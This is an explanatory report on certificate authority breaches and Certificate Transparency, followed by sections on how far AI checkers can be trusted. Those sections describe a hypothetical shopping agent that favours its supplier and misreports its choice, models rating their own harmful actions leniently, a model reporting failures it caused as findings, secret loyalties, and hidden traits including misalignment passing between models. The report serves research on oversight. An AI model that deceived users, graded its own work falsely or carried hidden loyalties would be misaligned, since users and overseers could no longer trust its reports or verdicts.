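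The same attacker may have breached both Comodo and DigiNotar. A script on one of DigiNotar's servers contained a Persian phrase, supposedly meaning "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader", that had also appeared after the Comodo breach. The phrase was already public, so anybody could have copied it. As stronger evidence, someone using the name ComodoHacker online published a small program signed with the private key of the rogue Google certificate, so this person must have had access to that key. Fox-IT found several traces that pointed to Iran, including an address that the intruder exposed for a few seconds by mistake, but it did not name anyone in its public report.

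Mozilla gave three reasons for treating DigiNotar more harshly than Comodo. DigiNotar had told Mozilla nothing for six weeks, although some of the rogue certificates were for Mozilla's own site. Nobody knew how many rogue certificates there were, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla could resolve the Comodo breach by blocking nine known serial numbers in a Firefox update. Blocking known serial numbers would not have stopped the attack in Iran, because the Google certificate would not have been among them.

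Mozilla itself had delayed telling the public about the Comodo breach until 22 March, because it feared that attackers would block the Firefox update if they knew it was coming. It later called this the wrong decision.

Comodo's size probably also protected it. Mozilla had considered advising users to stop trusting Comodo's certificates but decided against it, partly because this could have broken a significant part of the legitimate web. DigiNotar's customers were mostly Dutch, so removing it disrupted far fewer people. On Mozilla's policy mailing list, the security researcher Gutmann (2011) remarked drily that the world had finally learned what it took for a browser maker to drop an authority. Some readers of Mozilla's announcement wanted Comodo removed too, but another replied that this would only teach authorities to hide their mistakes.

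That reply is partly persuasive. An authority that expects to lose its business over any breach has a strong incentive to hide one, and DigiNotar's silence gave it six more weeks of trading. Comodo's quick report and short list of certificates justify the different treatment. But we can't tell from Comodo's case what browser makers would have done if an authority of its size had been unable to identify all its rogue certificates. Removing that authority would have cut users off from a large part of the web, while keeping it would have left them open to interception.

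## How did the web reduce its reliance on each certificate authority?

Browsers now require authorities to publish the certificates they issue, so website owners can look for rogue certificates instead of waiting for an authority to disclose them. Browser makers have also removed several authorities from their root stores, including one of the largest. Any accepted authority can still sign a certificate for any site, but doing so in secret is much harder.

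### How a certificate gets into a public log

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs to which people can add certificates but from which nobody should be able to remove them. Three Google engineers designed it after the DigiNotar breach. Unlike the Chrome check that exposed the attack in Iran, CT is meant to cover every site. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the design, which now works like this:

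1. A website owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the applicant controls the site's name.
2. The authority prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. It sends this to several logs.
3. Each log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
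4. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website owner.
5. When someone visits the site, her browser rejects the certificate unless it carries enough promises from logs that the browser accepts. Chrome requires two, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days.
6. The logs publish the entry. The website owner, or a monitoring service working for them, reads the new entries and looks for certificates that the owner did not request.

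Certificate authorities had little reason to log their certificates. Logging by one authority doesn't make its customers any safer, because an attacker can try to get a fraudulent certificate from another authority that doesn't log. Google therefore planned to make Chrome reject unlogged certificates. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) compares this to playing chicken, since Chrome would have lost its users if it had done so while many sites still used unlogged certificates.

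The designers first wanted each certificate to carry proof that it was already in a log. But a log's operator keeps copies in several places and has to synchronise them before giving a new entry its position, which could take hours or even days after a fault. Laurie writes in a later magazine article, also titled *Certificate Transparency*, that authorities would not accept this delay. As a compromise, the designers let certificates carry a log's promise to add them later, which weakened the system.

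### Proving that a certificate is in the log

Someone who wants to check that a log contains a certificate could download the entire log, but a hash tree lets her do it with a few hashes. Take a log of eight certificates, A to H. The operator hashes each one, hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together:

```
                   root hash
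              /                \
          ABCD                  EFGH
         /    \                /    \
       AB      CD            EF      GH
      /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D        E    F  G    H
```

The operator signs the root hash (which is unrelated to root certificates) and publishes it. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes D, AB and EFGH. To check the proof, a person hashes C and combines the result with D to get CD. She then combines AB with CD to get ABCD, and ABCD with EFGH to get a root hash. If it matches the signed one, C is in the log, because nobody can feasibly find another certificate that leads to the same result.

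The proof needs one hash for each level below the top, which is log₂ *N* hashes for a log of *N* certificates. That is about 20 hashes for a million certificates and about 30 for a billion, which at 32 bytes each is less than a kilobyte. The number of certificates doesn't have to be a power of two. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) gives the example of a log with 13 records, for which the operator builds complete trees of eight, four and one and joins them.

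### Proving that nothing has been removed

A proof that C is in the log doesn't show whether other entries are missing. If the operator deleted B and recalculated the tree, C would still have a valid proof under the new root hash. To catch the deletion, someone who kept an old root hash must ask for a different kind of proof, which shows that the new log begins with the entire old log.

Suppose the log had six certificates yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root hash combined ABCD with EF. The operator now supplies ABCD, EF and GH. The person checking combines the first two and should get yesterday's root hash. She then combines EF with GH to get EFGH, and ABCD with EFGH to get today's root hash. If both match, the first six certificates have not changed, because both calculations use the same ABCD and EF. If the operator had replaced B, ABCD would be different and no set of hashes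 would produce both root hashes.

A dishonest operator could still pass both tests by keeping two trees. The operator would show the customer under attack a tree containing a rogue certificate for a bank, and show the bank a tree without that certificate. Each tree only grows, and every entry has a valid proof in its own tree. The bank and the customer would discover the deception only by comparing root hashes. Two different signed root hashes for the same number of entries would prove it, because the operator could not disown the signatures. Cox adds that the operator would have to keep lying to that customer forever, since her software would require every later version of the log to include what it had already seen.

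The 2013 design called for everyone who uses a log to exchange root hashes, but left the method to a separate document. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that no method has become a standard or gone into use, so this attack remains possible.

Browsers normally check only the promise, not the tree, partly because asking a log about a particular certificate would tell its operator which site the user was visiting. If a corrupt authority worked with two corrupt logs, an attacker could get a certificate that browsers accept but that never appears in public. Chrome checks a small sample of the promises it receives against Google's own records. This would probably catch a certificate used on hundreds of thousands of people, as in Iran, but could easily miss one used on a handful. It also makes the public depend on Google. Even so, a secret attack now needs the help or the keys of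 three organisations, up from one in 2011.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, would return to something like the original plan. Each authority would keep a log of everything it issues, and other organisations would check the log and sign it. Each certificate would contain proof that it is in the log.

### Who was watching 1.1.1.1?

Certificate Transparency (CT) makes rogue certificates visible but doesn't prevent them, so it helps only if someone checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address owned by the American company Cloudflare. Millions of devices use the service at this address to translate website names into network addresses. An attacker who used one of the certificates to impersonate the service could have seen which sites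 people looked up and sent them to fake ones.

According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said it had made an error entering the address while testing its systems. The certificates fit that account, since they named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and sites such as test11.hr, most of them unregistered. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it had no reliable way to detect someone intercepting traffic close to the user and could not verify Fina's statement that it had destroyed the private keys.

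Fina issued the first of the twelve certificates on 18 February 2024, and the first public report came 561 days later, on 1 September 2025. Fina revoked five of them within about half an hour and four others within about six weeks. The remaining three were still valid when the report appeared, and the oldest had been in force for over three months. Somebody at Fina therefore handled most of the certificates a second time to revoke them, yet Fina kept issuing more.

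All twelve certificates were in public logs, where anyone could have noticed them. Cloudflare was especially well placed to do so, since it runs its own log and a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. It gives three reasons for missing them. Its monitoring did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It had so many legitimate certificates, and filtered them so little, that its staff could not keep up with reviewing them. Because of that noise, it had not turned on alerts for all its domains. When outsiders reported the problem, Cloudflare misfiled the first two reports and acted on a third, which arrived through a public mailing list.

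Others could have looked too. According to Unmitigated Risk, a web security blog, the Fina authority concerned had about 201 unexpired certificates. One person could read them all in a day, and unregistered names would have stood out, but nobody outside Fina had a particular duty to check. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* says people are likely to catch rogue certificates for famous sites but may overlook those for small ones, whose owners often don't know which certificates they have. The Fina case suggests this is a little too optimistic about famous sites.

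Microsoft's root store and a European Union trust list included Fina, but the root stores of Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. Most browser users were therefore never at risk, though Windows users could have been. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it.

Cloudflare calls the discovery of the certificates lucky, but the logs were much more useful once someone had raised the alarm. Cloudflare had a list of nine of the certificates 15 minutes after it declared an incident, and soon had all twelve. Fox-IT, by contrast, never established how many certificates the intruder at DigiNotar had issued. But Cloudflare's list is complete only if Fina logged every certificate, which the industry's main rules for issuing certificates do not require (Ristic, 2026, *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*). Browsers require logging, but most of the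 programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 would have accepted an unlogged certificate.

### What happens to an authority that breaks the rules?

The main sanction against a certificate authority is removal from the root stores, which usually ends its business with websites. After the Comodo breach, it was still unclear whether browser makers would remove an authority that much of the web depended on. They eventually removed Symantec, whose certificates made up roughly 30 per cent of those in use in 2015.

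In September of that year, Symantec issued a test certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Google was watching the logs and announced the discovery within four days, whereas it took 18 months for anyone to notice Fina's first certificate. Further checks showed that Symantec had issued test certificates for 76 domains that belonged to others, and another 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had registered. Google demanded that Symantec log all its certificates. More failures emerged in 2017, and browser makers then announced that they would phase out Symantec's certificates. Chrome rejected the older ones from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

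Browser makers can remove an authority as large as Symantec, but it took them three years from the first discovery, and users still had to rely on Symantec for most of that time. Browser makers had good reason to go slowly. When they dropped the much smaller DigiNotar, Laurie recalls, people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically.

The usual way to reduce the disruption of dropping an authority is to reject only its new certificates and let the existing ones expire. This depends on knowing when the authority issued each certificate, and the authority writes that date itself. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese authority, had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated hash function. WoSign had also secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli authority. Mozilla stopped accepting certificates from either company dated after 21 October 2016.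 Because the companies could still backdate certificates, Mozilla could do little to enforce the cut-off except threaten to drop both entirely if it caught them doing so again. StartCom closed soon afterwards.

CT has since provided a better way to date certificates. Chrome and Mozilla both set cut-off dates in November 2024 for Entrust, a long-established authority. Cloudflare attributes this to concerns about Entrust's compliance with security standards. Chrome used the earliest timestamp from a CT log instead of the date in the certificate, so Entrust could not have backdated a certificate without help from a log operator. Entrust arranged for another authority, SSL.com, to supply its customers with certificates, which made the removal easier for websites and probably made the browser makers' decision easier.

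Browser makers can remove an unsafe authority only while they are free to decide which authorities to trust. Kong and colleagues warn that a recent European Union regulation, eIDAS 2, requires browsers to trust government-approved authorities and limits browser makers' power to remove unsafe ones. Fina is on the list of authorities approved to issue the type of website certificate the regulation covers.

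### Kazakhstan's state certificate

A government can also try to bypass the root stores by making people install an authority themselves. Browsers allow this because many companies run their own authorities to inspect traffic on their networks. Chrome does not require log promises for certificates from an authority the user has installed, so CT does not protect against this. Chrome also exempts these certificates from the fixed-key check that exposed the attack in Iran.

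In 2015 Kazakhstan asked Mozilla to add a state certificate authority to its root store. Mozilla refused after learning that the government meant to use it to intercept traffic. In July 2019 the country's internet providers began telling customers to install the state's certificate on their devices. Researchers at Censored Planet, a project at the University of Michigan, found a system intercepting connections to 37 domains, including those of Google, Facebook and Twitter. People who had not installed the certificate saw warnings or could not reach the sites. Those who had installed it saw nothing wrong, but the system's operators could read their messages and passwords.

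The government stopped the interception in early August and described it as a test. Two weeks later Google, Mozilla and Apple updated their browsers to reject the certificate even on devices where the user had installed it. The authorities tried again in the capital in December 2020 with a new certificate, and Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft blocked that one too.

This step was unusual because the browsers overrode a choice that users had formally made. It was justified because people had been told to install the certificate or lose access to ordinary websites. However, a state can get around such a block by issuing a new certificate or promoting a browser that accepts its certificates. Russia set up a state certificate authority in 2022, and the Russian company Yandex made its browser accept that authority's certificates.

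### Shorter lifetimes and more careful checks

When an authority signs a rogue certificate, users are exposed until the certificate expires or their browsers learn it has been revoked. Revocation has never worked well. DigiNotar's servers, for example, answered "good" when browsers asked about rogue certificates. Most browsers have since largely stopped asking authorities about individual certificates. Browsers can tell that a certificate has expired without being notified, so the industry has been shortening certificate lifetimes.

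The CA/Browser Forum, a group of authorities and browser makers, writes the main rules for issuing certificates. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. It also limited how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls a domain. Apple proposed the change, all four browser makers that voted supported it, and among the authorities 25 voted in favour, none against and five abstained. Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* sets out the dates for the lifetimes:

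| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The 200-day limit on certificate lifetimes is in force at the end of 2026. DigiCert caps its certificates at 199 days and will lower the cap to 99 days on 1 March 2027, two weeks before the next limit takes effect.

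A 47-day limit would have made little difference to the people in Iran affected by the DigiNotar attack. The intruder created the rogue Google certificate on 10 July 2011, so it would have expired on about 26 August. By then the mass interception had been running for three weeks, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate only three days later. The limit would have helped more against a certificate that nobody noticed for a year. Shorter lifetimes should also make it easier to remove an authority, because a browser maker that rejects only new certificates will have to wait less than seven weeks for the old ones to expire. However, websites have to renew their certificates about eight times a year, which in practice means automating renewal.

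Another new rule requires authorities to check from several places on the internet that an applicant controls a domain before they issue a certificate (CA/Browser Forum, 2024). An authority often does this check by asking the applicant to put a secret number on the website and then looking for it. The rule guards against an attacker who can divert internet traffic near the authority, send its request to their own machine, show the right number and get a valid certificate for somebody else's site.

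Authorities had to start checking from at least two remote locations in 2025. The minimum rose to three in March 2026 and four in June, spread over at least two of the regions used to allocate internet addresses, and it rises to five on 15 December 2026. With up to five locations, only one may disagree with the authority's own result. An attacker who diverts traffic in one part of the network will usually fail this test, but one who diverts the site's traffic everywhere will still pass because every location will receive the same false answer.

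The same rule applies when an authority looks up a CAA record, in which a domain owner lists the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. This lets a bank exclude, in principle, the hundreds of authorities it has never dealt with. But these checks only work if the authority carries them out. Fina signed certificates for an address it had not checked, and the intruder at DigiNotar controlled its signing servers.

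## How far can one AI model be trusted to judge another?

An AI model can catch many of another model's mistakes, but its approval is weak evidence that an agent acted for the user's benefit. Models tend to judge work they have just done too leniently, different models often make the same mistakes, and whoever controls a checker can bias it on purpose. A wrong verdict can also be hard to recognise. Cloudflare knew it had not requested the certificates Fina issued, but nobody keeps a comparable record of whether a purchase was good for the buyer.

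### How a checker reaches a verdict

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI judge as a function with two inputs, the material to evaluate and the context. The material may be a single answer, a pair of answers or a longer list. The context includes the instructions, the criteria and sometimes a few worked examples. The output can be a score, a ranking, a choice or a written explanation. The model does not learn from the case, because its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) stay fixed. Ordinary software then turns the output into something usable, for instance by picking out the score or combining several runs.

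Take an invented example. A user asks a shopping agent for comfortable wireless headphones for long flights, costing no more than $200. The agent's supplier also sells headphones. The agent compares two pairs and buys the supplier's own for $189, although a rival pair at $129 is just as comfortable, blocks as much noise and has a longer battery life. It tells her that it chose the best match for long flights. A checker then receives:

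1. A record of what happened, with her request, the product pages that the agent opened, the purchase and the agent's explanation.
2. A standard, such as "Did this choice serve the user's stated needs at a reasonable price? Answer from 0 to 10 and give reasons."

If a shopper paid $60 more for headphones with a shorter battery life, a good checker would detect this and might give the purchase 3 out of 10. If the software warns her about any score below 6, she can still return the headphones.

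The result depends heavily on the standard. If the checker were asked only whether the headphones met her request, 9 out of 10 would be a fair score, because they are wireless, comfortable and under $200. The checker would be correct under either standard, but she would get no warning under this one.

The format of the question also matters. The checker could compare the two pairs side by side and say which suits her better, but Al Masoud and colleagues report that AI judges' verdicts can depend on the order in which the candidates appear. Whoever runs the checker would do well to ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

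People usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. This gives a fair idea of its average quality but can miss the cases that matter most here. If the supplier's own products made up 2 per cent of purchases, a checker that wrongly approved every one of them and was right about everything else would still agree with people 98 per cent of the time. The human verdicts may also be wrong, since the people giving them see the same record as the checker. In Li's example, two simulated shoppers with different needs had identical conversations with the assistant, so no judge could have told them apart.

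### Where someone could influence the verdict

A supplier or an outsider could influence the checker at several points. In the headphone case, they might do the following:

| Part of the process | The supplier | An outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Includes many examples that favour its own brand | Publishes slanted text where the supplier collects data |
| Weights | Puts a biased version of the model into service | Breaks in and replaces the model |
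| Instructions | Asks only whether the product met the request | Gains access to the instructions and changes them |
| Serving, which means running the model for users | Sends some cases to a weaker model, or alters the score afterwards | Takes over the server that returns the verdict |
| Evidence | Leaves the $129 pair out of the record | Writes a misleading product page |

An outsider usually has to break into a system to change an AI checker's weights, instructions or server. Influencing the evidence is easier, because anyone who sells a product can write its product page, and the checker has to read that page to do its work.

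The supplier can influence all five, in some cases without falsifying anything. A narrow question, or a record that leaves out the rival pair, could pass for an ordinary design decision. The user of an online checker is also in a worse position than someone with a suspect compiler, who has the executable on her own disk and can compare it with other people's copies. The checker runs on the supplier's computers, and its user normally sees only the verdict.

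### Do models go easy on their own work?

The easiest way to check an agent is to ask the same model whether it did well. This is already common in coding, for example, where agents often review their own changes to a program. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how well such self-review works with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The researchers kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared. In one version, the model saw the action in a fresh conversation, as material supplied by a user. In the others, the action appeared as something the model itself had just done, and it rated the action either in the same response or when the user asked afterwards. The quality of the action therefore could not explain any difference in the ratings.

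In one test, AI models rated proposed fixes to real programming problems from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran each fix to see whether it worked. When the models gave ratings in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working fix had about a 99 per cent chance of scoring higher than a failing one. When they rated fixes they had just written, the chance fell to 92 per cent if they were asked afterwards and 89 per cent if they gave the rating in the same response as the fix. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for fixes that didn't work.

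The effect was sometimes much larger. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite also happened, but 5 to 10 times less often.

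Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference. The bias depended mainly on where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably help. According to an online summary of *Self-Attribution Bias*, the problem is relatively easy to avoid by copying the record into a new conversation. A company might be tempted to ask a follow-up question in the original conversation instead, because this costs less when the system has already processed that conversation.

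The same company could easily overestimate its checker, because developers often test checkers on fixed examples produced by other models or people, where the bias is weak or absent. A shopping agent might judge other agents' purchases well in such a test, then approve its own purchase of $189 headphones. The experiments were fairly simple, though, and don't establish how large the effect would be over a task with many steps.

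A fresh conversation may not remove a related bias. Earlier studies cited by Khullar and colleagues found that models choosing between answers favour their own and those of closely related models. One explanation is that models give higher marks to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is. Some of this preference is harmless, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better.

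Even a model with no such preference may miss faults in its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November report by the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so their work had plenty of faults for a reviewer to catch.

In an earlier round of the project, a model misjudged its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the other models, although its own set-up had caused them.

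### What does a second checker add?

A second AI checker helps only with the cases that the first one misses, so its value depends on how far their mistakes overlap. Suppose that agents betray their users in 1,000 purchases and that each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of them. If the checkers err independently, the second will miss about 10 of the 100 cases that the first missed. If they tend to miss the same kinds of cases, it might miss, say, 60.

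| Of 1,000 betrayals | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkers miss | 10 | 60 |
| Only the first misses | 90 | 40 |
| Only the second misses | 90 | 40 |
| Both catch | 810 | 860 |

The two independent checkers together miss 1 per cent of betrayals, while the overlapping pair misses 6 per cent. In both columns, each checker misses exactly 100 cases on its own, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference. Finding it requires giving both checkers the same betrayals and counting the cases that both miss.

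Adding a second checker also increases false alarms. If each checker wrongly warns about 5 per cent of honest purchases, and their mistakes are independent, the user gets warnings about nearly 10 per cent of them (1 − 0.95²). She may start to ignore all warnings if too many are needless, much as Cloudflare's staff could not keep up with certificates that were nearly all legitimate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure of overlap called error consistency. Let *o* be the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and let *e* be the share one would expect if their mistakes were independent. The measure is then

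(*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The measure is 0 if the models' mistakes are independent and 1 if the models are always right and wrong together. For the overlapping pair, *o* is 0.86 + 0.06 = 0.92. Two independent checkers that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so *e* is 0.82. The result is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56.

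For questions with several possible answers, this measure is flawed because it counts two models that give different wrong answers as agreeing. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a version that counts only matching answers as agreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies do make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards:

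| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

(The 60 per cent here is not the same quantity as the 60 per cent in the invented example. It is how often two wrong answers match, not how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.)

On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A user who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

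Choosing a checker from a different company seems to help only a little. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company matched on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on HuggingFace. On HuggingFace, sharing a basic design added another 8 points. More accurate models also matched on wrong answers more often.

Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions. Many have one especially tempting wrong answer, so random guessing is too low a baseline. Also, if the answer key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, the study counts a shared error, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. But neither problem easily explains the extra overlap between models from the same company.

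Answering exam questions is also very different from judging whether a purchase served someone. In a third test, closer to that kind of judgement, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions. Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with their own for 450 pairs and found that the models tended to depart from the human rating in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65. This may overstate the problem, because if a human rating was itself inaccurate, all the models would appear to err together.

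Overlapping mistakes also distort the verdicts of AI judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, this overrated weaker models, because their wrong answers were marked right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge had got the question wrong. A weak checker would therefore approve the mistakes it shared with a more capable agent and also raise false alarms about that agent.

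Goel and colleagues tested this more directly. They asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with answer options and once without. Nine models then judged the answers given without options, and had no answer key. The more a model's multiple-choice answers resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Models similar to the judge may also have been more accurate, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

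For example, a large Qwen model judged that a much smaller Qwen model had answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, and that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had answered 67 per cent correctly. This put the two models in the wrong order, because the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model had scored 51 per cent.

None of this requires favouritism. If an agent and its checker have both learned from the same misleading reviews that the supplier's headphones block more noise, the checker will approve the purchase. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026. If the trend has continued, today's checkers make fewer mistakes, but a second model misses a larger share of those that remain.

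### Programs that failed together

Engineers found the same problem in ordinary software. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who had never worked together made mistakes on the same ones.

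AI models are probably less independent of one another than the students' programs were. Companies train them on much of the same public text with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of other models. The figures from 1986 and 2025 are not directly comparable, but both show that separately developed systems make some of the same mistakes. Using separate developers reduces these shared mistakes but does not eliminate them, and only testing the models on the same cases can measure how many remain.

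An AI checker has to be right about every purchase that anyone brings to it, so Wheeler's reply that diverse double-compiling depends on only one pair of inputs does not apply to AI checkers. Two sound checkers may also give the same purchase a 6 and a 7, so the user can learn very little from a small difference between them.

His other reply, that two teams won't write the same backdoor by accident, should also apply to a bias that someone deliberately put into an AI model.

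### What is a secret loyalty?

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular party's interests and the people who run, audit or use it don't know. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls this party the principal, which could be an actor such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. In the headphone case, the principal would be the company that sells the $189 pair.

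Kwon and colleagues distinguish a secret loyalty from an open one, such as a published rule that a shopping agent prefers its supplier's brand. Customers, journalists and regulators can object to a published rule, and customers can take their business elsewhere. A secret loyalty avoids these pressures, so Kwon and colleagues argue that it needs technical defences, which they say researchers have neglected.

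They also argue that secret loyalties are more manageable than the general problem of AI models developing bad goals by accident, because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives a tester something to look for. In the headphone case, a tester could swap the two brand names in the record and change nothing else. If the checker were more forgiving whenever the supplier's name was on the more expensive pair, the tester would have good evidence of bias.

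The argument is reasonable, but the tester has to think of the right beneficiary, and could easily miss a loyalty that might affect only a few unusual cases. A positive result would not establish intent, because a model could also favour a famous brand if its training data contained a lot of praise for it. In experiments, researchers have produced both tampered judges and hidden loyalties that outside tests missed.

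A checker from an unrelated supplier could be more useful here than against honest mistakes. Suppose the headphone company has biased its own checker to approve all 1,000 betrayals that involve its products. A second checker from the same company might well approve them all too, but an unrelated checker that misses 10 per cent would still catch 900. The unrelated checker would fail to help only if the same party had also influenced it, or if it had picked up the bias by training on the other model's output.

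Who controls the second checker therefore matters more than whether its average error rate is small. The user may not be able to find out who controls it, since two shopping services with different names can run on the same company's model.

### A chatbot that looked up its owner's views

Kwon and colleagues mention a model in public use that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This description fits Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that his stance could provide context, and answered "Israel".

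Others got similar results. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that the model consulted Musk's positions when the agency asked whether people should colonise Mars. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it did the same for questions about abortion and American immigration policy, but not for one about the best type of mango. The behaviour was not consistent, however. One user who asked about the Middle East saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

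Willison got Grok's general instructions by asking for them. They called for sources that represented all sides of a controversial question and did not mention Musk. His best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. In support of this, he found that when he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok compared the arguments at length and did not search for Musk's posts.

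The company gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. If that is right, Grok did not have a secret loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody put the behaviour there on purpose. The behaviour was not well hidden either, since users could read the searches on their screens. The explanation fits Willison's tests well, but outsiders could not check it against the model's training.

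A checker with the same habit would be a poor judge of its supplier's headphones. It might look up the supplier's claims about them and treat those as the correct answer, even though it was instructed to assess the headphones fairly. Someone who read only those instructions would find nothing wrong, just as with the clean source code of Thompson's compiler.

xAI responded by adding a line to Grok's instructions, which told it to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder reports that the company had also promised a fix to the underlying model. Anyone can read the new line, but users would have to keep asking Grok questions to find out whether the habit has gone.

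## Can a hidden trait pass from one AI model to the next?

A hidden trait can pass from one AI model to another through training data that never mentions it, at least when both models started as copies of the same one. The effect is much less reliable than Thompson's compiler backdoor, and in experiments it usually weakens over generations. It matters because models now help make other models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that models write training data, filter it, label which answers are better and judge the results. A flaw in one model could therefore reach its successors, including models that people use as checkers.

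### A love of owls, taught through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. A model called the teacher has some trait. A second model, the student, trains on the teacher's output about something unrelated and picks up the same trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment in these steps:

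1. Give the teacher a standing instruction such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, without the instruction.
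5. Ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that trained on numbers from a teacher with no instruction.

In a version about politicians, the student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. Reading the numbers would not have helped anyone predict this. A simple statistical classifier, given one sequence from a biased teacher and one from an ordinary teacher, would pick the biased teacher's sequence only about 53 per cent of the time.

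Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers. The traits they passed on included misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour.

### Why a shared base model matters

A base model is one that developers train further to make other models. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed between models with the same base but mostly did not pass between models with different bases.

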